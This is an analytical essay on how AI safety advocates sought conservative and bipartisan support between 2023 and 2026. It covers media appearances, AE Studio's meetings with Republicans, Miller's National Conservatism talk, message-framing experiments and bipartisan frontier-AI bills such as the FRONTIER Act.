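In 2023 somebody in the AI safety community suggested that Eliezer Yudkowsky ask to appear on Glenn Beck's show. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, believes that superintelligent AI would very probably kill everyone. Beck is a conservative broadcaster with a large and loyal audience. Within about a month, Beck had made two hour-long segments on AI, one of them an interview with Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. He discussed extinction without apparent disbelief, cited Yudkowsky, and seemed open to an American pause on national security grounds.

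The person who suggested that experts appear on Glenn Beck's show disliked Yudkowsky, but thought other experts would soften the message and make it sound less crazy. They hoped Beck's older viewers would vote and write to their members of Congress. Beck had reportedly said that Geoffrey Hinton and others had turned him down for political reasons. The person would have been just as happy with Rachel Maddow, a liberal host, but she wasn't offering to have the experts on.

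One person objected that no cause can have the support of both parties, because people who want the government to act need the left and people who want to stop it need the right. On this view, AI safety requires the government to act against the wishes of a powerful industry, so its advocates should choose the left, and they will lose support there with every conservative they win over.

Others answered that both parties distrusted China and supported Ukraine. The Ukraine example became weaker in April 2024, when more House Republicans voted against military aid than for it. China was a better example. That same month, large majorities of both parties in Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. So the claim that no cause can have the support of both parties is too strong, though a foreign company is an easier target than an American one, and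 Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing the law.

A narrower objection was that progressives, who are influential in universities, the press and the civil service, would take AI safety less seriously if its best-known figure appeared with Beck. Supporters of the idea replied that people promote books on conservative programmes all the time and liberals rarely notice, because they don't watch. They thought a scientist with a nonpartisan warning might even find it easier to get on MSNBC after appearing on Fox News. Their reply is plausible for a single interview, but less so for a regular guest whose clips circulate online.

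As a compromise, some people suggested that experts brief Beck privately so that he got the facts right, and appear in public only if the issue began to drift left. They also suggested that experts could start with neutral programmes. Somebody pointed out that always accepting neutral invitations and never conservative ones would help to polarize the issue. And if experts wait until the issue drifts left, conservatives will have more reason to distrust them.

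The objection that later drew the most attention was that Yudkowsky's appearance with Beck would associate AI safety with the right and lead the parties to take sides sooner. The objector joked that if Yudkowsky kept appearing with Beck, and the more optimistic researcher Paul Christiano with Maddow, the right might settle on a 99% chance of extinction and the left on 20%. The serious concern was that if each party hears from a different expert, the experts' disagreements can become partisan ones.

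In July 2025 someone asked the objector whether he still held this view, now that concern about AI seemed more likely to become associated with opposition to Trump. He replied that he had probably been wrong two years earlier and now thought such appearances were great. He had already made one himself.

The commenter may well have been Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo appeared on Beck's programme in April 2025, which fits the comment. The commenter didn't explain why he thought he had been wrong in 2023. Republicans had since taken control of the government, which is a good reason to talk to conservatives in 2025 but doesn't show that the earlier advice was mistaken.

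Kokotajlo's interview with Beck is a good example of an expert reaching conservatives without changing the argument. The Blaze's *'Permanent dystopia'* (2025) reports that he told Beck the leading companies openly intended to build AI better than humans at everything and were in a "reckless race". He had left OpenAI because it put little effort into learning how to control such systems. None of these points is particularly conservative. He also had credibility from speaking against type, since he had worked for one of the companies he was criticizing and, by the article's account, was among those who gave up millions in equity.

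Beck continued to warn about AI. In July 2025, according to The Blaze (2025), which belongs to the media company he founded, he compared Elon Musk's new model Grok 4 to "an alien life form" and thought it might be one of the last steps before AGI. The article is among the documents for a House meeting on July 16. It is hard to say whether Beck's warnings moved his audience, but they did not depend on Yudkowsky appearing.

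### AE Studio's meetings with Republicans

AE Studio, the software company that used the sovereignty argument, spent several months before the 2024 election meeting Republicans. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, published that November, describes what the company learned.

The company had surveyed effective altruists and alignment researchers earlier that year, and more than 98% of respondents identified as something other than conservative, a category that includes libertarians and centrists as well as the left. A movement looking for conservative messengers therefore had very few of its own. Readers of the post blamed different things, including the community's early hostility to religion, its norms about transgender people's pronouns, and its roots in the San Francisco Bay Area.

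AE Studio's staff met people connected with the House task force on AI, senior congressional staffers and think-tank researchers. They began with the technology, explaining how little anyone understands about how models work internally and how predictably models improve with more computing power. They then described weak security at the leading laboratories and Chinese theft of American technology. They discussed policy only after their listeners had absorbed this, and by then the Republicans in the meetings were often proposing measures themselves, including more money for the AI Safety Institute and preparations at the Pentagon.

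Advocates also presented AI risk as a conservative concern, arguing that conservatives want to preserve what earlier generations built and that human extinction would end all of it. They compared alignment research to the work of Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who insisted in the 1950s on thinking through nuclear war when most people refused to.

AE Studio reported that Republicans were most receptive when its staff approached them as "authentically in-group", and concluded that the movement needed genuine conservatives rather than people posing as them. One reader, a sceptic of AI doom who had been voting for conservatives, suggested that conservatives had heard too many exaggerated warnings from the left and were on guard against arguments with a hidden agenda. To many of them, "alignment" meant making a chatbot share the politics of the company that built it. A conservative speaker would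 ease some of that suspicion.

It is hard to tell how much the conservative approach achieved, because AE Studio was reporting on its own meetings and had no comparison group. Wasil had also found staffers open-minded in 2023, without a conservative pitch. Many of AE Studio's listeners might have responded to the technical explanation from anyone.

Another reader objected to mentioning ideology at all, saying that a sound argument should work on everyone and that labelling it conservative invites liberals to reject it. AE Studio replied that the issue was already becoming partisan, noting that five Democrats and no Republicans had recently signed a letter asking OpenAI about its safety procedures. It suspected that members of both parties would have signed such a letter six to eight months earlier. That was a guess, but the reply makes sense. Neutral language is a good way to keep an issue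 from becoming partisan, but it doesn't help much once one side has stopped listening.

### A Manhattan Project for alignment

When Republicans asked how to solve the problem, AE Studio proposed a public-private research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It would fund many unusual approaches to alignment in the expectation that most would fail and a few would matter a great deal. The company said lawmakers were receptive, especially when it presented the effort as a way to keep America's technological lead.

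AE Studio was already doing this kind of research. It acknowledged in a footnote that it had at first been reluctant to promote its own line of work in Washington, but people had advised it to be more direct. The company disclosed its interest and may well have been right about the research. Still, it had a financial reason to prefer grants over restrictions as the remedy, and it was the only source on how well that remedy was received.

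One supporter worried that Congress might fund a project to make AI safe, and that the person put in charge might then care more about beating China. This fear was reasonable, because a politician who had agreed to a "Manhattan Project for AI" could easily have supported the one that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that same month, which was meant to build AGI.

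AE Studio also told conservatives that alignment did not require slowing down. The alignment tax is what developers give up to make a system aligned, and AE Studio hoped for what it called a negative one. Alignment would then make systems more capable, and companies would pursue it for profit. AE Studio thought a Republican government would not tolerate a significant positive tax.

A critic in the comments made three objections, the simplest of which concerns the definition of the alignment tax. Let *C* be the lowest cost of building any system with a given level of ability, and *A* the lowest cost of building an aligned system with the same ability. The tax is *A* − *C*. Since *C* is the minimum over all systems, including aligned ones, *A* can't be lower than *C* and the tax can't be negative. AE Studio could still be right that some alignment research makes AI more useful, but at best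 the tax would be zero.

The critic next argued that a benefit from some alignment research doesn't show a benefit from all the research needed to prevent a catastrophe. Training chatbots to follow instructions made them much more useful. But the argument depends on companies profiting from every precaution needed for a system that could escape human control, and the evidence doesn't show that they will.

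His third objection was that being able to behave well is different from actually doing so. With a weak model, the two improve together, because the model often fails by not understanding what people want. A superintelligent system would understand, but the difficulty would be making sure that it acted on that understanding. There is no obvious reason why solving this would also make the system more capable.

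If these objections are right, AE Studio was giving policymakers false hope. The critic thought officials needed to hear that serious regulation and a slower pace would very probably be necessary. He would have bet at ten to one that Republicans would accept large sacrifices before alignment turned out to require none for the most dangerous systems. Neither he nor the company had much evidence about what Republicans would accept, but his priorities seem right, because politicians can change their minds about a sacrifice but can't make it unnecessary.

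### Ball's case for Republican leadership

AE Studio cited Dean Ball, a policy analyst sceptical of broad AI regulation. In *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, an essay published that November in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball argued that Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously.

Ball thought Democrats tried to advance all their priorities with every policy, a habit the columnist Ezra Klein calls "everything-bagel" liberalism. His main example was the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It covers three categories of bias and recommends consulting environmental groups, among many others, about the trade-offs of using AI. Ball did not object to this as voluntary advice, but state legislators had begun writing the framework into bills. He thought the everything-bagel approach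 left no room to concentrate on the technical problem and had already turned many Republicans against AI safety.

He drew on the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins, who describe the Democratic Party as a coalition of social groups and the Republican Party as the vehicle of an ideological movement. Democratic leaders have to offer each group something concrete, while Republican leaders can win support by pledging loyalty to broad values. That might leave Republican leaders free to hire good scientists and let them work.

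Ball described this as an opportunity rather than a prediction. Republicans would first have to be convinced that the risks deserved study, and AI safety advocates would have to compromise and form narrow alliances with people they otherwise disagreed with. He considered catastrophic risk a scientific concern that did not yet justify strict regulation, and he proposed research, testing and partnerships with the leading companies.

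This falls far short of the licensing system that the four senators outlined in April. Grossmann and Hopkins's account may explain why Republicans would support only research. An ideological movement that believes in limited government can fund science without betraying its principles, but it will find it much harder to let officials stop a company from releasing a product.

Ball joined the White House in 2025, where he had a chance to act on his own advice. He helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, which called for investment in understanding and controlling AI systems as well as much faster development and fewer rules. This was roughly what he had described as possible in his essay.

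### Miller at the National Conservatism conference

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, had been active in effective altruism for years and also called himself a conservative. In September 2025 he spoke in Washington at the National Conservatism conference, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, including members of the Trump administration. He published the text as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025).

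Miller argued that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He began with extinction, but because he had found many listeners strangely unconcerned about it, he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He predicted that AI tutors would teach children the values of the Bay Area, and that AI workers would cross America's digital borders, take everyone's jobs and never assimilate. Families would live on welfare, young people would prefer artificial lovers, and the industry would worship a "sand-god" made of silicon.

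He then attacked the race with China, which AE Studio had used as a selling point. Like Mark Beall, he thought the real opponent was the AI itself. He believed the race would end in disaster for both countries, and that once both governments understood this, neither would want to cheat on a global ban.

That conclusion depends on how sure governments are that they would lose control. Let *p* be the probability that a country loses control of a superintelligence it builds in secret, *L* the loss if that happens, and *G* the gain if it keeps control. Cheating is a bad bet only when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*. Miller put the chance of doom well above 50% and regarded the loss as total, so for him cheating was obviously a bad bet. A government that thinks its engineers can keep control will put *p* near zero, and may decide that a decisive advantage over its rival is worth the risk.

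Miller wanted treaties and strict regulation. He also wanted AI developers to become outcasts, and urged his audience to treat them as "traitors to our nation" and "apostates to our faith". Afterwards he reported good questions and plenty of interest from conservative media.

Ball, AE Studio and Miller all addressed the right, but Ball wanted research, AE Studio wanted research that would help America win, and Miller wanted to shut down AI development altogether. Conservative framing evidently does not determine which policy an argument supports, so an AI safety group that recruits conservatives should expect them to promote their own policies.

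Kaj Sotala had expected to approve of Miller's talk but thought it did more to demonize people than to find common ground. Miller had listed Rationalists, members of an online community that overlaps heavily with AI safety, among those with a utopian faith in AI. Conservatives who believed him would discount some of the people who knew most about the danger. Sotala also asked what liberals would think if they heard that superintelligence was a left-wing, globalist project, since some might then support it.

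Miller replied that stigma was the main source of social power available, and that technical safety work often just made companies look responsible. Stigma may slow an industry, but a speech that calls developers "our political enemies" works against Miller's stated aim of keeping AI from becoming a partisan issue, even if it persuades everyone in the room.

### When tailoring becomes misleading

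Miller defended choosing different arguments for different audiences. With conservatives, he stressed the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, and he suggested talking to liberals about inequality between AI trillionaires and everyone else. Using both arguments isn't factually dishonest, because mass unemployment could damage families and widen inequality at the same time.

The remedies are harder to reconcile. Miller warned conservatives that a universal income would turn every mother into a "welfare queen", but many liberals who worry about inequality would want such an income. An advocate who condemned it to conservatives and hinted at it to liberals would mislead at least one audience. Advocates can check for this by asking themselves whether they would mind if each audience read the speech they gave to the other.

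Miller's identity raised a different problem. Someone asked whether he really opposed atheism and transhumanism (the hope of using technology to transcend human limits), and suggested that pretending to would be manipulative. Miller answered that he had been an atheist for several decades and was now agnostic, and that he didn't object to modest genetic selection but did oppose replacing humanity with machines. His alarm about AI was clearly sincere, but he had disparaged "liberal Bay Area atheists" before a largely religious audience without mentioning his own years as an atheist, and some listeners may have taken him for a believer.

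Misleading listeners about a speaker's identity is more serious than an ordinary omission because they use that identity as evidence. If a Christian trusts a warning partly because the speaker seems to share her faith, and the speaker doesn't, she trusts the warning more than she should. The same applies when an advocate poses as a Republican. AE Studio's advice against feigning allegiance was therefore sound for ethical as well as practical reasons.

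Tailoring can also tempt a speaker to exaggerate. Miller told the conference that the more people know about AI, the more likely they generally think doom is. When a reader pointed out that many well-informed people work on AI without believing doom is likely, Miller conceded that he should have said "AI risks and AI safety" instead of "AI". Even if the corrected claim is true, this may be partly because worried people are more likely to study the risks. Another critic of the talk thought advocates' first duty was to help people tell real dangers from false ones, which a speaker cannot do while using whatever claim persuades best.

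Leaving out a drawback is misleading if knowing about it would change the listener's decision. Advocates who believed AI companies had to slow down could honestly begin with Chinese espionage, but telling a senator that safety had no drawbacks would have been dishonest. AE Studio seems to have believed its claim about the alignment tax, in which case it was at worst mistaken. Anyone who repeated the claim only because Republicans liked it would be deceiving them.

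Even an honest appeal can win support for the wrong goal. After the conference, some people in AI safety doubted that national conservatives would make reliable allies, because several of the conservatives' complaints were about AI with left-wing values. A company could answer those complaints with a right-wing chatbot, and Musk's Grok was already an attempt at one. Others replied that allies need only agree on stopping the most dangerous development, whatever their reasons. That is true only while they still have those reasons, and a right-wing chatbot could remove some of them without making AI easier to control.

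## Experiments on changing the frame or the speaker

Anyone who proposed a new frame or a conservative speaker assumed it would win over Republicans without driving away Democrats. Wasil and AE Studio couldn't test this in their meetings, but climate researchers have tested the same idea in experiments for more than a decade. There is much less evidence on AI.

### How an experiment separates the frame from the speaker

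In a survey experiment, researchers assign people at random to read different versions of a message, then ask all of them the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large enough difference in their answers probably comes from the message. Researchers test a frame by changing only the argument, and a speaker by changing only the name attached to the argument. If they change both together, they can learn whether the combination works, but not whether the argument or the speaker made the difference.

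A message's effect on Republicans is the average answer of Republicans who read it minus the average answer of those who did not. Its effect on Democrats is calculated the same way. The advocates needed a message that raised Republicans' average answer and did not lower Democrats'. A smaller gap between the parties would not be enough, since the gap also shrinks when Republicans' average stays the same and Democrats' falls.

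Measuring *R* and *D* separately requires a large sample. An experiment with 1,600 respondents and eight messages has 200 people for each message. If about half of them support a policy, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is roughly 10 percentage points. With 80 Republicans in each group, the margin on *R* is about 15 points, and the margin on the difference between *R* and *D* is about 22. Most messages move opinion by a few points at best, so a study of this size can easily miss a real difference between the parties.

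Effects can also fade quickly. Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for governor of Texas let political scientists randomize where and when it ran about $2 million of advertising. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) found in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* that the ads had a strong effect on voters, but most of that effect disappeared within about a week. Survey experiments usually measure opinion minutes after people read the message, before any opponent has answered it.

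Even a lasting change in public opinion may not change how legislators vote. In 2025 CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, showed 1,202 adults arguments for and against regulating AI programs that make decisions. Afterwards, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats wanted such programs to pass a government test before use. The test would check for biased decisions as well as security flaws, so the mention of bias did not put many Republicans off in this setting. Congress did not enact the test. Its members also have to consider donors and party leaders, whose influence these surveys don't measure.

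### Security and moral frames for climate change

The closest precedent for the national-security framing is discouraging. Myers, Nisbet and colleagues (2012), in *A Public Health Frame Arouses Hopeful Emotions about Climate Change*, assigned 1,127 Americans to read one of three news articles, which presented climate change as a danger to the environment, public health or national security. The researchers sorted the readers into six groups by their existing views, from alarmed to dismissive. In all six groups, the health article was the most likely to make readers hopeful. The security article seemed to make doubtful and dismissive readers angry.

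A security framing was supposed to reach those readers. Myers and colleagues were cautious about the finding, and they measured emotions rather than support for a law. Perhaps people who already saw climate change as a left-wing cause resented the attempt to lend it the prestige of the armed forces. If so, the same framing might have been safer for AI in 2023, when fewer people had come to see the issue as left-wing or right-wing.

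Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested moral reframing, or arguing for a policy in terms of the other side's values. They drew on research suggesting that liberals judge moral questions mainly by care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), they had people read a text presenting environmental damage as harm to nature, a text presenting it as contamination of something pure, or a neutral text on another subject. Conservatives who read the purity text expressed environmental attitudes about as favourable as those of liberals. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), they reported similar results on other issues. For example, conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage after an appeal to patriotism, and liberals became more supportive of military spending after an appeal to fairness.

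These results support what Miller and AE Studio were trying to do. But the 2013 experiment on purity had only about 300 participants across its three versions, and small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it. Larger tests of related ideas have been less encouraging. Bernauer and McGrath (2016) replaced the usual case for climate policy with arguments about jobs, health or community, and concluded that such simple reframing was unlikely to increase public support.

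*Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, including an appeal to conservative moral values. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policy the most, by 2.6 percentage points. Neither study repeated Feinberg and Willer's experiment exactly, so they don't refute it, but an advocate should expect to gain a few points of support rather than eliminate a partisan gap.

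### Conservative speakers on climate change

The evidence for changing the speaker is better. *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications About Climate Change* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) tested messages from different sources, including Republican politicians and military leaders. The results suggest that Republicans listen more readily to their own side. *Correcting Misinformation about Climate Change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) corrected false claims about what scientists believe and attributed the correction to different people. Republicans who spoke against their party's apparent interest were the most persuasive. This fits the idea that support from an unlikely source is stronger evidence.

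*Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising* (Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea in a real advertising campaign rather than within a survey. The campaign ran online videos for a month in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers were Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman; Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian; and Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general. In a sample of 1,600 people, the campaign produced an increase of several percentage points in Republicans' acceptance that climate change is real, caused by humans and harmful. The researchers did not run the same videos with liberal speakers, so some of the effect may have come from the information itself.

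Such people are hard to recruit. Inglis lost his seat in a 2010 Republican primary, partly because he had accepted climate science. An ex-congressman can still persuade some voters, but Trump's opinion matters more than any other Republican's. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* summarizes a randomized POLITICO/Public First experiment on hypothetical bills. The median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month more in taxes for a bill he endorsed, and on some measures his endorsement had more than twice the effect of one from other Republican lawmakers. Trump's opponents would give up about $33 a month in savings to resist a bill he backed.

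The experiment was not about AI, and people spend hypothetical money freely. Still, it suggests that the speaker with the largest *R* may also have a clearly negative *D*. A retired general or a pastor would persuade fewer Republicans but would probably alienate fewer Democrats too.

Brodeur tested messages about AI's energy use and found that attributing them to a scientist or a journalist made very little difference. Negative messages raised support for regulation whoever delivered them. This suggests that advocates gain little by replacing one neutral expert with another, but it provides limited evidence about Republican messengers, since neither speaker belonged to a party.

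### Warnings about China

Whether a warning about China unites or divides the parties may depend on when people hear it. In a 2019 experiment, Myrick had Americans read an intelligence summary of threats to the United States (*Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, 2021). When she attributed it to the Trump administration, Republicans and Democrats showed signs of moving further apart.

In September 2023, political scientists repeated and extended the experiment with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans. Three groups read the same warning about China's armed forces, spying and subsidies, attributed to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. A fourth group read nothing. The warning increased support for tougher policies towards China in both parties, whoever gave it, but Democrats and Republicans did not dislike each other any less. The researchers thought the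 messenger no longer mattered because both parties had by then accepted that China was a threat.

This is the best evidence that a China frame can satisfy the advocates' condition on *R* and *D*. But the policies that gained support included higher military spending and less scientific exchange with China, neither of which is a precaution against losing control of AI. Less exchange could also obstruct joint work on safety. The people who read the warning also had to write down their thoughts about it, while the fourth group had no similar task, so part of the effect may have come from thinking about China at length.

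The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, had tested messages about AI and China several years earlier. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, told Americans that an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a further message:

- a National Security Council official argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China;
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
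- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the common good of humanity.

The official's and Hawking's messages did little to change respondents' preferences, but Musk's warning made respondents 27% less likely to agree that the United States should invest more in military AI. GovAI changed both the speaker and the wording, so the results don't show whether respondents were reacting to Musk or to his argument. GovAI did not analyse the results by party.

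Respondents also saw little conflict between racing and cooperating. The correlation between support for military investment and support for working with China was −0.05. People who had read Musk's warning were more likely to treat the two as alternatives. An advocate who uses China to interest people in AI policy therefore can't assume they will see how racing could harm cooperation unless somebody explains it.

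Mentioning a foreign rival can change support for AI weapons considerably. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), Gallup found that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons, but 53% did if another country was working on them. Competition seems to sway voters less on safety rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most would choose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, though Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats. TIME described a poll in which voters of both parties favoured some limits on AI development for "safety and national security". Because that wording combines two reasons, the poll can't show which one persuaded Republicans.

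### Extinction and weapons messages

No published experiment seems to have compared framing catastrophic AI risk as a national-security threat with framing it differently, and reported the effects on Republicans and Democrats separately. The advice to use security language for AI has therefore rested on analogy, meetings and indirect evidence.

Experiments on other warnings about AI show that the length of the message matters. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested a single sentence warning that AI could "spell the end of humanity". Support for AI development was 55% among people who read it and 58% among those who read no message. In May 2024, other researchers tested a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's errors, its threat to jobs and its use in surveillance. On seven-point scales, readers' expectations of AI's effects fell by 0.80 points,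 but their support for federal regulation rose by only 0.21. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article but could not screen the control group this way because it had no article to read, so the two groups may have differed somewhat in patience.

Tone may affect whether concern about AI leads to support for regulation. In another experiment, on 1,200 Americans, a frightening message about extinction raised people's estimates of the risk the most, but a more hopeful one increased support for regulation the most, partly because it convinced people that regulation could work. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause.

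*From Catastrophic to Concrete* comes closest to comparing security messages with extinction messages. On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each American respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the one in each set most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Each person saw a given message about three times, alongside different alternatives.

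Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. The messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to a "security-oriented worldview". This somewhat supports talking to Republicans about misuse. It also fits the four senators' bill, which covered weapons and left out loss of control.

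The method can't show that the messages about weapons changed any minds. Nobody answered without reading messages, so there is no baseline, and a theme can rise in the ranking only if another falls. A message about extinction could come last and still make people more supportive. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly received message could distort its average. A line about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme, and a weak message could have done the same to extinction. The result also varied somewhat by age, with existential risk ranking fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

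People are also poor judges of what will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a test of climate messages on 350,000 people. Beforehand, participants said they wanted gentle, polite appeals, but they responded better to urgent messages that told them what to do. The preference for messages about jobs over those about extinction could be misleading in the same way.

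Extinction did equally poorly in a British experiment with a better measure. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal from the research group Social Change Lab, proposed testing messages in Britain and the United States and counting real actions as well as intentions. In the British test of 3,467 adults, extinction scored 14 on an index of willingness to act, compared with 100 for environmental harm and 58 for job losses. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Environmental harm was not among the American themes, which may be part of the reason jobs came first there. The British test can't show how Republicans would respond, and getting people to protest is a different aim from winning a senator's vote.

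*On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a larger Seismic Foundation survey often cited alongside these tests, measured worries rather than the effects of messages. Of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with current rules by three to one. Trippenbach and colleagues add that the same respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. A politician could reasonably conclude that voters would welcome regulation but would not punish anyone for failing to deliver it.

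Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tested that conclusion with party labels attached. They work with the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that had campaigned against blocking state AI laws. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and told each one about a candidate with a randomly chosen party, Democratic or Republican, and one of three randomly chosen positions on AI. Trump voters and Harris voters both became more favourable to candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Trump voters turned against Republican candidates who wanted to block state AI laws, but only in strongly Republican states.

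The finding about liability is more secure than the one about red states. There are 36 combinations of three positions, two candidate parties, two kinds of voter and three groups of states, and a few are likely to look striking by chance. Toscano and Stone also tested statements by Josh Hawley, Pope Leo XIV and others, but removed the speakers' names. The 44% agreement with Hawley's statement that AI works against "the working man" therefore measures support for his argument, not his effect as a messenger.

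One of their ordinary survey questions is more useful for the choice between misuse and loss of control. They asked when AI companies should face major financial penalties, and 70% of respondents chose the case where a system gave instructions to a terrorist, while 69% chose the case where one went rogue and shut down a power plant. If voters treat the two dangers so similarly, sponsors may not have needed to drop loss of control to keep the public's support. But shutting down a power plant is far less severe than ending humanity, and penalties after an accident are easier to accept than a licence beforehand.

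### What carries over from climate change

Republican and Democratic leaders had disagreed about climate change for years before researchers tested conservative messages on it, which was not the case for AI in 2023. *How new issues become polarized*, which combines a survey of state legislators with case studies of state laws, found broad support for AI policy in both parties while the subject was new, even for some of the more controversial kinds of regulation. Hatz and colleagues found that local Republican officials were also becoming more supportive.

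People without settled opinions are usually easier to persuade, so a well-chosen frame might have changed opinions about AI more than the climate experiments suggest. But they are also more likely to follow a leader, who can repeat a message for years, while an advocate may get one article or meeting. The climate experiments also found more promising effects from changing the speaker than from changing the wording.

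Republicans' and Democrats' views of AI companies may partly follow those of their leaders. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026, after Trump had returned to the White House. Leaders' opinions can't be the whole explanation, since the gap for Anthropic was only 1 point in 2026 even though the administration had attacked the company. Still, no experiment on wording alone has produced a comparable change between the parties. In 2023, persuading a few prominent Republicans not to denounce safety rules may have been more useful than finding better words for the rules.

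## Whether the strategies won lasting support from both parties

Nobody has run the experiment that would show whether security language wins Republicans over to precautions against AI catastrophe, but events since 2023 are a rough substitute. Advocates made the security case under a Democratic president, and then under a Republican who had promised to undo his predecessor's AI policy. Those who think it worked usually point to bills with sponsors from both parties. That is one of four results they could have in mind:

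- shared concern, where politicians in both parties say publicly that the danger is real
- shared sponsorship, where members of both parties put their names to the same bill
- enacted law, which Congress passes and the president signs or fails to block
- survival, where a policy made under one party's president continues under the other's

One Republican and one Democrat, out of 535 members of Congress, are enough to make a bill bipartisan. But a law usually needs the support of 60 senators, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes.

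None of the four would show by itself that the framing was responsible. Showing that would require evidence that measures justified on security grounds got further than comparable measures justified on other grounds, or that politicians changed their positions when the argument changed and little else did.

### Bills with sponsors from both parties

Sponsorship by both parties is the advocates' best result, although it began before the security argument was common. In September 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal published a short framework for an AI law in which security was only one of several concerns. The framework called for an independent body to license companies that build powerful general-purpose models, a right to sue for people harmed by AI, export controls against China and Russia, and protections for consumers and children.

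In September 2025 they introduced a narrower bill, S. 2938. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), it would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of adverse incidents, including loss of control. The department maintains the country's nuclear warheads, so the bill comes close to a pure security framing. Yet the sponsors kept loss of control, which the four senators had dropped in 2024. Hawley also has far more standing with Trump's voters than Romney had.

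The most detailed proposal came from the House, where Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to Leicht's *The Flood*, it ran to nearly 300 pages and would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law. In return, the industry would get preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws. The override would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which also reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

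Prominent AI safety groups turned against the draft because of preemption, which had already been controversial for a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had backed the four senators' bill, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht says the advertisements barely mentioned the safety provisions and linked preemption to school shootings. He thought other politicians would learn from the campaign that they would face hostile advertisements if they tried a new compromise on AI safety.

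Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the part of the draft on the Commerce Department and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Obernolte as sponsor, with five original cosponsors. Developers' duties would increase with their size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, and reports of safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

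*Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, collects praise for the revised bill, including from groups that had disliked the draft. As a press release, it leaves out people who still disliked the bill. Even Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, one of the bill's warmest supporters, expected passing such a bill to be "a pretty heavy lift".

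The two sponsors of the leading bipartisan bill argue for it differently. Obernolte talks about catastrophic risk, clear rules for developers and American leadership. Trahan, the Democratic sponsor, presents it as an alternative to the security agencies, although the title of the bill's chief official includes the word "security". She told an audience that included Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing Vermont senator, that she wanted AI safety at the Commerce Department, in public view, instead of "buried inside the national security apparatus".

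More bills followed in the summer. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced one that would require companies to be able to shut down their most advanced models. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Lieu, 2026) describes a separate bill by Moran that would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches.

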